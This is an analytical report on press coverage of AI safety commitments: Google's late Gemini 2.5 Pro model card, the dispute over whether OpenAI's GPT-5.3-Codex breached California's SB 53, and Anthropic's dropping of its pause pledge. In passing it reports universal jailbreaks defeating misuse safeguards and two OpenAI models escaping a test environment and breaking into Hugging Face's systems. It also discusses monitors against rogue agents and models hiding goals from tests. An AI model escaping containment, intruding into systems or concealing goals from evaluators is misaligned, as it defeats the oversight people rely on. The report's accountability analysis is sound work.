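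Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the whole model family was generally available, and a separate report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that the card was six pages long. They quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called it "meager" and suggested that Google might have released the model before finishing its testing, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. A Google spokesperson said any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

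On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that contained results for specific tests. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

### From Fortune to Westminster

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI models, took up the complaint. Its briefing paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, listed the events by date and linked to the TechCrunch article and Fortune's first report. The group's volunteers then emailed their representatives and asked them to sign a letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The influence of the press is unusually easy to trace here. The parliamentarians wrote in the letter that Google had refused to confirm government testing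 "when directly questioned by journalists", as Fortune had reported in April.

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) appeared on 29 August with 60 signatories, and three more have signed since. Only 14 of the 63 are members of the House of Commons. Another 22 sit in the House of Lords, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and two bishops, and 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories come from more than ten parties. The headlines about "UK lawmakers" were accurate, but readers might have assumed that all 60 could vote on a British AI bill.

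The letter relies on the Seoul commitments, particularly paragraph VIII, which requires companies to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks. It also criticizes Google for publishing no safety report at release and only a "minimal" card a month later (in fact 22 days later). It does not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The signatories asked Google to define "deployment" to include any model the public can use, give a timetable for publishing safety reports, and name the outside testers for each model, with the dates of their tests.

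Harry Booth reported in an exclusive for TIME that Google had given the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, access to the model only after releasing it to the public. The signatories had not known this. Google told Booth that it had also shared the model with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The late testing is arguably more serious than the late report, since a government evaluator can't find a problem before release without access to the model.

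Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, covered the letter for Fortune the same day. She quoted Google's statement that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", but did not say when the institute got access. A Fortune reader would reasonably have assumed that the British government had checked the model before its release. Both articles also dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early, although an April article in Fortune had given the right month. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, summarised the demands three days later and attached the letter.

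### Google's defence

Google told TIME and Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. That claim is easier to defend for the late report than for the secrecy about testers. The passages of the Seoul commitments quoted in the letter and the articles set no deadline for publishing test results. The signatories implicitly recognised this by asking Google for a timetable. PauseAI was similarly careful in its briefing, accusing Google of breaking only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment.

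The promise to explain the role of governments was much clearer. Google did not answer Fortune's question about it in April. It gave the answer to TIME in August, nearly five months later. Describing the model as "experimental" was also weak, because anyone could use it. The signatories wrote that such a model "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

Some specialists thought the campaign had chosen the wrong target. One AI safety researcher argued in a forum discussion that public release is a poor time for such reports, because most of the risk comes from powerful models that companies use internally. He accepted that Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments but did not care much about those particular commitments. PauseAI wanted to hold Google responsible partly to make AI laws easier to pass later.

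Neither the articles nor the letter mentioned a relevant footnote. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google required internal approval of a dangerous model's safeguards only before "general availability" deployment, which it defined as public deployment "intended for production use" without significant restrictions. Google could therefore call a model experimental and argue that the rule did not apply yet, however many people were using it. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was not yet dangerous, as Google concluded, the rule would not have covered it anyway. But Google could use the same loophole to release a more capable model before its safeguards were approved. The signatories' first demand would close the loophole, though they don't seem to have known that Google had written it into the framework.

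The framework would not have supported their main complaint much, because Google had not promised to publish a report for each model. Its section on disclosure covered only models that had reached a threshold and posed a serious, unmitigated risk, and even then Google aimed to inform governments rather than the public.

### Missing reports and weak clauses

A missing report is easy to verify. Fortune's reporters only needed to know that Google had promised a document and not published it, and they could ask a spokesperson when it would appear. To report the exception in Google's framework, they would have had to find it in the text, compare it with other companies' policies, and explain why it mattered before anyone had used it.

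Kahn and Nolan's article of 17 April shows the difference because it covers both kinds of story. Their account of Google's late report was accurate and detailed, but they repeated Fortune's misleading claim about OpenAI and "critical risk" models, again without the conditions. The reporters and the deadline were the same, so the difficulty of the material probably explains much of the gap in quality.

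But a late or missing safety report does not prompt a political response by itself. OpenAI published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late in early 2025, the same delay as for Google's card. As of August, xAI had published no report for Grok 4, released in July. TIME mentioned both cases, but neither had prompted a similar letter from PauseAI UK. The group's director, Joseph Miller, told the magazine that it had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The press reported Google's omission within days, but parliamentarians responded only after five months and pressure from a campaign group.

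The weapons pledge is a different kind of counterexample, since many outlets covered the deletion of a clause within a day. Like the missing report, it could be explained in one sentence. A weak clause can get as much coverage as a missing report if its subject is familiar and the change is obvious. Google's exception about other companies was on a less familiar subject, and the change was harder to notice.

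Simplicity also helped the parliamentarians, who could ask for a date and a list of names without technical knowledge. Google gave TIME some of the names as soon as the letter became news. But the letter had no legal force, and Google admitted no breach.

The table covers the February framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute. It has the six questions, applied to Google's framework, and an extra column showing which articles quoted the promises they discussed. TIME gets no credit for discovering when the British institute received the model, and Stein-Perlman scored low partly because his note was short.

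| Source | Names a threshold | Explains the capability | Names a safeguard | Compares versions | Finds an unannounced change | Gives conditions of an exception | Quotes the promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stein-Perlman | No | No | Yes | No | No | In part | Yes |
| Nolan and Kahn, Fortune, 9 April | No | No | No | No | No | Seoul commitments only | Yes |
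| Kahn and Nolan, Fortune, 17 April | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| TIME | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nolan, Fortune, August | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

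## The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law, early 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Within five days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of omitting a safeguard that the company's Preparedness Framework required at that level. The group could also accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, an option the British parliamentarians did not have when they wrote to Google in 2025 to accuse it of breaking its word. The Midas Project's case depended on how to read one row of a table.

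### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks, meaning roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The framework must also cover risks from models that the developer uses internally, such as a model getting around human oversight.

Under SB 53, a developer can change its thresholds and safeguards as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who thought the law set a very low floor, which was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. But a company breaks the law if it departs from its plan while the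 plan is in force. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the Midas Project's newsletter, Gallagher put the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation and OpenAI's value at $730 billion. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project could publicise its allegation but could not itself sue under the law.

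### One row, two readings

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in force when the company released the model. Its row on High cybersecurity capability, shortened, reads as follows.

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Associated risk | Automated attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could also compromise its ability to track and reduce all other risks |
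| Safeguards | Security controls; misuse safeguards "for external deployment"; misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment"; help with cyberdefence |

Long-range autonomy, one of OpenAI's research categories, is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack, without a human directing it. Misalignment safeguards are protections against the model itself, such as a monitor that blocks an AI agent's harmful actions.

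On a literal reading, a model that reaches High needs everything in the safeguards column. The misalignment entry sets only one condition, large-scale internal use by OpenAI, and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI evidently knew it could set conditions in that column, because it limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment.

OpenAI reads the two columns together. It titled the safeguards column "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk. Misuse safeguards address the risk of more cyberattacks. Misalignment safeguards address the risk of a model escaping OpenAI's control, a risk OpenAI described as arising in conjunction with long-range autonomy. On this reading, a model without such autonomy would not pose that risk and would not need those safeguards.

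OpenAI's table of research categories lists a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, which is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model also has High or Critical capability in any tracked category. This supports the idea that OpenAI was worried about the combination. But it also makes the misalignment safeguard in the High row for cybersecurity look redundant on OpenAI's reading, since the combination would already call for a report. OpenAI presumably meant that safeguard to add something, because it did not put one in the High rows for biology or AI self-improvement.

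The other passage is in an appendix on what counts as an adequate misalignment safeguard. OpenAI listed five claims that could support a finding of adequacy, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI would support this claim with tests showing that the model lacks long-range autonomy. Under the literal reading, OpenAI could still have used GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company, but only after producing evidence that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement does not apply until the model has that autonomy, so much of the dispute was about the burden of proof.

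The literal reading fits the whole text better, but OpenAI had some grounds for calling the wording ambiguous. Stein-Perlman had noticed the problem ten months earlier in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability but added "probably", and wrote in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". His uncertainty supports OpenAI's case that a careful reader could be unsure. It also means that anyone at OpenAI who followed public criticism of the framework could have fixed the sentence before a model reached the threshold.

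### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous, and that readers might think it required the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in future versions of the framework.

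The note appears near the end of the document. In the introduction, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards". A reader who stopped there would reasonably have assumed that this meant all of them. The Midas Project's allegation was about safeguards against misalignment, not misuse. OpenAI did have misuse safeguards in place. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, could suspend accounts, and asked some frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. OpenAI also disclosed weaknesses in these safeguards. Outside testers found six universal jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to write a single message that, with repeated attempts, defeated the safeguards on 78% of a set of prohibited requests.

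OpenAI was unusually frank about misalignment. It had been monitoring its staff's use of models like GPT-5.3-Codex for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop a model from doing harm. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the literal reading is right, that admission nearly concedes the case. OpenAI believed the monitoring still gave some evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave.

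OpenAI's position therefore depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" this capability in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The company said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." But OpenAI also admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had not defined a threshold for it.

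One proxy it named was Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model performs through a computer's command line. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77% on the latest version, up from 64% for its predecessor, and OpenAI advertised the improvement. A better score does not prove that a model can run a cyberattack unsupervised, but without a cut-off, outsiders cannot tell at what score OpenAI would have reached a different conclusion.

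Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes "did not demonstrate" look like a fairly narrow claim, but it does not settle the question either, because a model can work for a long time under human direction.

### Different standards of proof

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity capability as a precaution. It did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it could not rule it out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main tests: competitive hacking puzzles, attacks on known types of flaws in web applications, and multi-step operations in a simulated network. OpenAI considered these results necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

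OpenAI did not apply the same caution to long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this capability, especially since a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous tasks. The group also thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's interpretation, writing that the passage "was not ambiguous" and that the stricter policy was the right one. He also argued that OpenAI was in trouble even if its interpretation was correct, because it had said in April 2025 that it needed to develop tests for long-range autonomy and still had no adequate ones. He thought OpenAI should treat a model as capable of long-range autonomy until the company could show otherwise, and pointed out that OpenAI's own marketing emphasised how autonomously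 GPT-5.3-Codex worked.

He wrote that OpenAI admitted it could not rule out "High capability in autonomy", but the framework has no High threshold for autonomy, which is only a research category. The framework also has no general rule that OpenAI must assume a model has any capability it cannot rule out. OpenAI had chosen to be more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy, which is inconsistent but not obviously a breach.

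Mowshowitz said he had not seen a credible argument that OpenAI might have complied, but the heading of the safeguards column and Stein-Perlman's footnote provide at least the beginnings of one. A court might also have to consider the chief executive's right under the framework to accept remaining risks, although OpenAI does not appear to have relied on this. The case against OpenAI is stronger than the case for it, mainly because the company wanted to benefit from a condition it had no reliable way to test. But the violation was not as clear-cut as most of OpenAI's critics suggested.

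OpenAI presented its note in the system card as an explanation of what it had always meant, so it did not need to go through the procedure for amendments. But if the literal reading was correct, the note effectively removed a requirement just as a model triggered it. Anthropic's insider footnote had a similar effect in May 2025, though Anthropic at least amended the text, so readers could compare the two versions.

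### From launch stories to an accusation

The first reports concentrated on what the model could do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself* singled out the Terminal-Bench score, the kind of result that OpenAI was also using to judge autonomy. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) corrected headlines claiming that the model had built itself, explaining that OpenAI had used it for jobs such as debugging and managing deployment. Fortune (2026) paid more attention to the framework on launch day, reporting the High rating and explaining that OpenAI would not release such a model without safeguards. That is the general rule on release, whereas the disputed entry covers use by OpenAI's own staff.

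Nolan's article of 10 February turned the dispute into a news story. She presented it as a possible first test of SB 53, explained OpenAI's interpretation, including the words "in conjunction with", and reported that the company had no definitive test for autonomy. She treated this condition much more carefully than Fortune had treated OpenAI's clause about rivals in 2025. She also asked the attorney general's office for comment, which the newsletters had not done.

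Nolan's article described the safeguards as protection against an AI "going rogue" but did not mention that the requirement applied only to large-scale internal deployment. Readers would have thought that OpenAI had sold an unsafe product to the public, when the alleged breach concerned the company's internal use of the model. Fortune also had to soften the article's presentation, changing the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation and moving the company's denial higher up. The article's web address still contains the words "openai violated californias ai safety law", followed later by "watchdog claims".

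Nolan quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had written on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". She did not mention that Encode had co-sponsored SB 53. Calvin therefore knew the law well and had an interest in seeing California enforce it.

Mowshowitz published his post after Fortune's article and repeated the attorney general's response. He quoted OpenAI's note in full, along with its definition of High, so his readers could see the company's defense. He also referred them to analyses by the Midas Project and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had noticed the missing fine-tuning promise in 2025. Adler had also found OpenAI's explanation unconvincing.

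Gallagher's later account was shorter and more one-sided. It reported OpenAI's defence accurately and cited Mowshowitz and Adler as concluding that the language was not ambiguous, but it omitted Stein-Perlman's earlier doubts, which would have made it more balanced. Gallagher's more useful point was that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

None of these writers quoted the disputed entry in full, though it is only 13 words long. Stein-Perlman came closest, with a paraphrase that kept "for large-scale internal deployment". Mowshowitz gave more space to OpenAI's explanation of the text than to the text itself. General news outlets seem not to have covered the dispute, though this is hard to confirm.

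People could understand the accusation without having seen the table. Mowshowitz thought the main advantage of SB 53 was that critics could now simply say that OpenAI appeared to have broken the law. Because the accusation was so simple, it was also easy to leave out the wording it depended on.

### No public action from the attorney general

A representative of the California attorney general told Nolan on 10 February that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but could not confirm or deny an investigation. This appears to be the office's latest public statement on the case. Neither Gallagher, who wrote after 20 March, nor Nolan, who returned to the subject on 25 July, reported an investigation, lawsuit or penalty. The office does not have to announce its investigations, so one may still be under way.

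It is also unclear whether anyone filed a formal complaint. Nolan and Gallagher described an allegation published by the Midas Project but did not mention any filing with the state.

A fine would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision. Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars, which would require more than one violation. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid a fine that size. He was also uneasy about the incentives, because the law could punish OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it.

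Companies can reduce that exposure by writing a separate document for the law. Gallagher criticised Anthropic's compliance framework for defining levels of risk without attaching binding protections to them. OpenAI now also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was online by May 2026. It defines loss of control partly as autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. SB 53 lists the same four crimes, so OpenAI probably wrote the definition with the law in mind. If OpenAI now relies on this document to comply with SB 53, a future breach of the Preparedness Framework might not break the law. In February, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and did not tell Fortune that another document applied.

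### The wording after February

The safeguard soon mattered for other models. In March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with protections for High cybersecurity capability. The system card again included a section on misalignment and internal deployment.

By July, OpenAI's interpretation was a weaker defense. Two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026), they reportedly acted independently for days, which would seem to meet the definition of long-range autonomy. Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now". The models were newer, so the incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same capability in February. But OpenAI could no longer plausibly treat the combination of hacking skill and autonomy as a future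 problem.

This time Nolan listed all four protections that High cybersecurity capability triggers and specified that the one on misalignment applied to large-scale internal deployment. Her fuller account of the clause appeared in Fortune five months after she first reported that OpenAI might have violated it.

OpenAI had promised in the framework to review it at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026. A review need not produce a new version, and there is no sign that this one did. OpenAI announced the rewrite of the framework in August, but two weeks later *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. So by 1 September, almost seven months after calling the wording ambiguous, the company had apparently not published the clarification it had promised. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring as its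 approach to models used internally.

The table omits the questions about earlier versions and unannounced changes because OpenAI did not publish a new framework. The "exception" is the condition about long-range autonomy. An extra column records whether the writer made clear that the disputed safeguard was for internal use.

| Source | Names a threshold | Explains the capability | Names a safeguard | Gives conditions of the exception | Mentions internal use |
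|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nolan, Fortune, February | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mowshowitz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gallagher | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nolan, Fortune, July | Yes | For Critical only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

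## Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, nineteen days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its promise to pause whenever it could not make a model safe enough. The change was easier to follow than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on 13 words in a table. TIME, CNN, The Wall Street Journal, The Hill, Engadget and Semafor all covered Anthropic's decision. Their readers learned that the promise was gone, but most learned little about the 19-page document that replaced it.

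### The old promise and its exception

Anthropic made the promise to pause in 2023. In version 2.2, it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The promise covered Anthropic's own models and applied regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic's pause commitment was never quite unconditional. Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis traces an exception for less careful rivals, which had made competition a permitted reason for weaker safeguards since 2024. That history makes the February decision look less abrupt than it did in the headlines. But the old exception applied only if a rival had already gone ahead without adequate safeguards, or was about to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic was now willing to do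 so first.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models were available by the time such a study finished. The second reason was that the US government had shown little interest in AI safety rules. The third was that Anthropic might be unable to meet its own future requirements alone. It cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security against theft is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

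The third reason is the strongest. A company that expects to break a promise does better to admit it early, and Anthropic noted that it could instead have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy. The first reason is less convincing, because uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is usually an argument for caution. Anthropic had treated it that way when it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

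### Plans, reports and promises about competitors

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. A table lists both for each of four capability thresholds. If AI could automate the work of large research teams, for example, Anthropic recommended that every developer make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. For its own part, Anthropic planned projects including ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but it did not promise that these would be enough.

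Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, describes the projects in more detail. Anthropic called the goals "not hard commitments" but promised to grade its progress openly. It also said it would try not to lower goals just because it had failed to reach them.

The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. Each report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public, plus any internal model that adds significant risk, such as one that carries out large-scale research without supervision. Anthropic must describe the dangers, its evidence and its protections, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling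 Officer approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

What remains of the pause is in an appendix on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
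| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground alone. Anthropic also admitted that it would often lack the information to know which situation applied. The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, which Mowshowitz considered the most likely case.

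### TIME's exclusive

Billy Perrigo, who had covered the launch of Claude Opus 4 for TIME, broke the story. He had reviewed the new policy and interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He reported in his first sentence that Anthropic was "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy".

Anthropic's announcement was much less direct. It described the old system of conditional commitments, listed that system's successes and failures, and introduced "more realistic unilateral commitments", but never used the word "pause". A reader could have finished it without realising that Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known promise, so TIME's plain statement was valuable in itself.

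Perrigo also reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders both thought the company was ahead in the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Those are the two main conditions in the first row of the table. He covered the second row less completely, reporting Anthropic's commitment to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts. Kaplan told him that if all competitors were "transparently doing the right thing", Anthropic would do as well or better. Perrigo left out the restriction to highly capable models, so his readers would have thought the delay could come sooner than the text requires.

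He also slightly overstated the old rule. He wrote that it had "categorically barred" Anthropic from training models above a certain level without appropriate safety measures, but the rule had an exception for reckless rivals. This simplification was common, and Anthropic's own employees had encouraged it.

Perrigo asked Chris Painter of METR for an outside view. Painter liked the emphasis on open risk reporting and public roadmaps, but he worried that losing binary thresholds could allow a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases gradually and nothing sets off an alarm. He also thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI capabilities. Painter criticized the policy's design, which is rare in a news report, and his criticism would apply even if Anthropic kept every promise in the new version.

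Kaplan denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn" and argued that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping model training "if competitors are blazing ahead". In version 3.0, Anthropic likewise warned that the world might become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, but it added that "this situation has not yet arisen". CNN, Engadget and The Hill all quoted from the warning and left out the qualification. Their readers would probably have thought Anthropic was responding to something that had already happened.

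### The Pentagon in the same headline

On the day Anthropic published the policy, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth gave him until Friday to let the military use Claude without the company's restrictions, or risk losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement.

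The headline of Duffy and Eadicicco's CNN article, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, placed the decision "in the middle of an AI red line fight with the Pentagon". In the text, which the Canadian broadcaster CP24 also carried, they wrote more cautiously that it was "not clear" whether the change was related to the meeting. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* went further, calling the combination of the policy change and the Pentagon dispute "arguably" chilling. It also complained that neither Anthropic nor TIME had mentioned the Pentagon's campaign. Gizmodo found it "hard not to read the change in that light".

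Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* for The Hill, gave the best account of how the policy change related to Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth. She explained the safety policy first, then described the dispute and specified that it concerned Anthropic's usage policy, a separate document about what customers may do with Claude. Hegseth's demands were about the usage policy, so dropping the promise to pause did not give him anything he was reported to have asked for.

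The timeline also makes it unlikely that the dispute caused the rewrite. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said in an online discussion that staff had been talking about something like version 3.0 since January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. Mowshowitz, who reproduced the exchange, had also confirmed that the board approved the changes only "very recently", so the dispute could have affected the date of publication. CNN was right to call the link "not clear", given what its reporters knew that day.

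CNN made a different mistake by reporting that Anthropic now suggested its "race to the top" had not worked out. Anthropic had hoped that companies would copy one another's safety policies, and it listed this among its own policy's successes because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. It was disappointed by the lack of agreement about risks and the slow pace of government action. Shapero correctly reported the first of these disappointments.

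Among the shorter reports, The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". GigaLaw's two-sentence digest, *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment*, mentioned the role of competitors but described pausing as a regular practice rather than something Anthropic had promised to do under certain conditions. It said Anthropic would end the practice if a rival released a comparable or better model. Semafor wrote that the old rule required the company to be "certain" that its AI would be safe, a much higher standard than keeping risks below acceptable levels.

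CNN, Engadget and Semafor all relied on TIME's interview with Kaplan. They reused his remark about competitors blazing ahead, but neither they nor Shapero repeated the conditions for a delay. Perrigo's most quotable material spread quickly, but those conditions, which made the new policy more than a simple retreat, went mostly unreported outside TIME.

### What Mowshowitz added

Mowshowitz published his two posts, both under the main title *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on 1 and 3 April, five weeks after the news reports. The first was about broken promises, and the second went through the document. Five of his points are about changes that a reader could check against the text.

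| Mowshowitz's point | What the text shows | In CNN, Engadget, Shapero or Semafor? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations are gone | Correct: none of the four thresholds covers hacking, though version 2.2 had listed it only as an ability to investigate | No |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons are gone | Correct: both weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological ones | No |
| Computing-power checkpoints are gone | Correct: Anthropic had planned full tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements, and now reports by the calendar | No |
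| There is no gate before release | Mostly correct: executives still approve releases, but the policy sets no general standard that a model must meet first | Only as the end of the pause |
| The bar for automated research is very high | Correct, but the bar is not new | No |

TIME came closest to covering the fourth point when it reported that Anthropic had scrapped its promise not to release models without guaranteed protections, but its story was about the pause rather than the list of risks.

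The removal of the cyber category is the most surprising of the five. OpenAI had rated a model High for cybersecurity less than three weeks earlier, and Google also tracked the risk. Anthropic did not mention the change in its announcement. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic might have removed the category because its models would pass every test, and he asked for a better explanation. He also suggested that future Risk Reports include a section called "Risks Not Considered", where a sentence or two might be enough to explain each omission. Such a section would make unannounced deletions much easier to spot.

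His claim about the missing gate needs some qualification. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant decisions on development and deployment, and Anthropic plans to keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must also publish a discussion of how that model changes the latest Risk Report. But Anthropic itself writes the discussion and judges whether the argument is good enough. As Mowshowitz put it, a company can always produce a "self-convincing safety case" if the release matters enough to it.

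The two-years-in-one measure for automated research closely resembles the upper research threshold in version 2.2. The lower threshold, for entry-level research, had disappeared. The new measure requires AI to speed up progress by 100%. Mowshowitz reported that Claude Opus 4.6 put the current speedup at about 9% and GPT-5.4 Pro put it at about 30%. He expected the real figure to be higher, but still wanted an intermediate threshold. Anthropic had conceded in the policy that adding earlier thresholds "may be sensible".

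He also doubted that the planned protections matched the danger. They would help prevent theft and misuse, and detect harmful goals that a model already had. But his main worry about automated research was that AI systems would improve one another so quickly that people lost control, and he found nothing in the plans that would prepare Anthropic for this.

Mowshowitz was wrong on at least one point when he wrote that Anthropic would not delay if it tried hard to match rivals' strong safety measures and failed. That is true only of the third row of the competitor table, which covers copying a particular protection. If all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic promises to delay until it matches them. A TIME reader who accepted Kaplan's assurance would have been closer to the text on this point.

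Mowshowitz then worked through Anthropic's first Risk Report, a 104-page document. Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It argued that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, that its tests had found no such goals, that the model could not hide them from those tests, and that its abilities were limited anyway. Mowshowitz accepted the conclusion but thought it rested mainly on the last two arguments. His criticism was that a model capable of hiding its goals would also pass the tests, so the evidence weakens as models improve. He compared the situation to a time bomb that was not yet about to go off. The news reports mentioned the new Risk Reports only as a form of transparency and did not discuss whether they can reveal the dangers they are meant to assess.

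### Headline or detail

Mowshowitz thought TIME was right to report that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. He said The Wall Street Journal's framing left a lot out but didn't seem wrong. He wrote that he would normally have paid closer attention to the policy's exact wording. He thought readers' trust in the company mattered instead, because Anthropic could change the text at any time and relied on flexible arguments rather than fixed rules. He preferred to call the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

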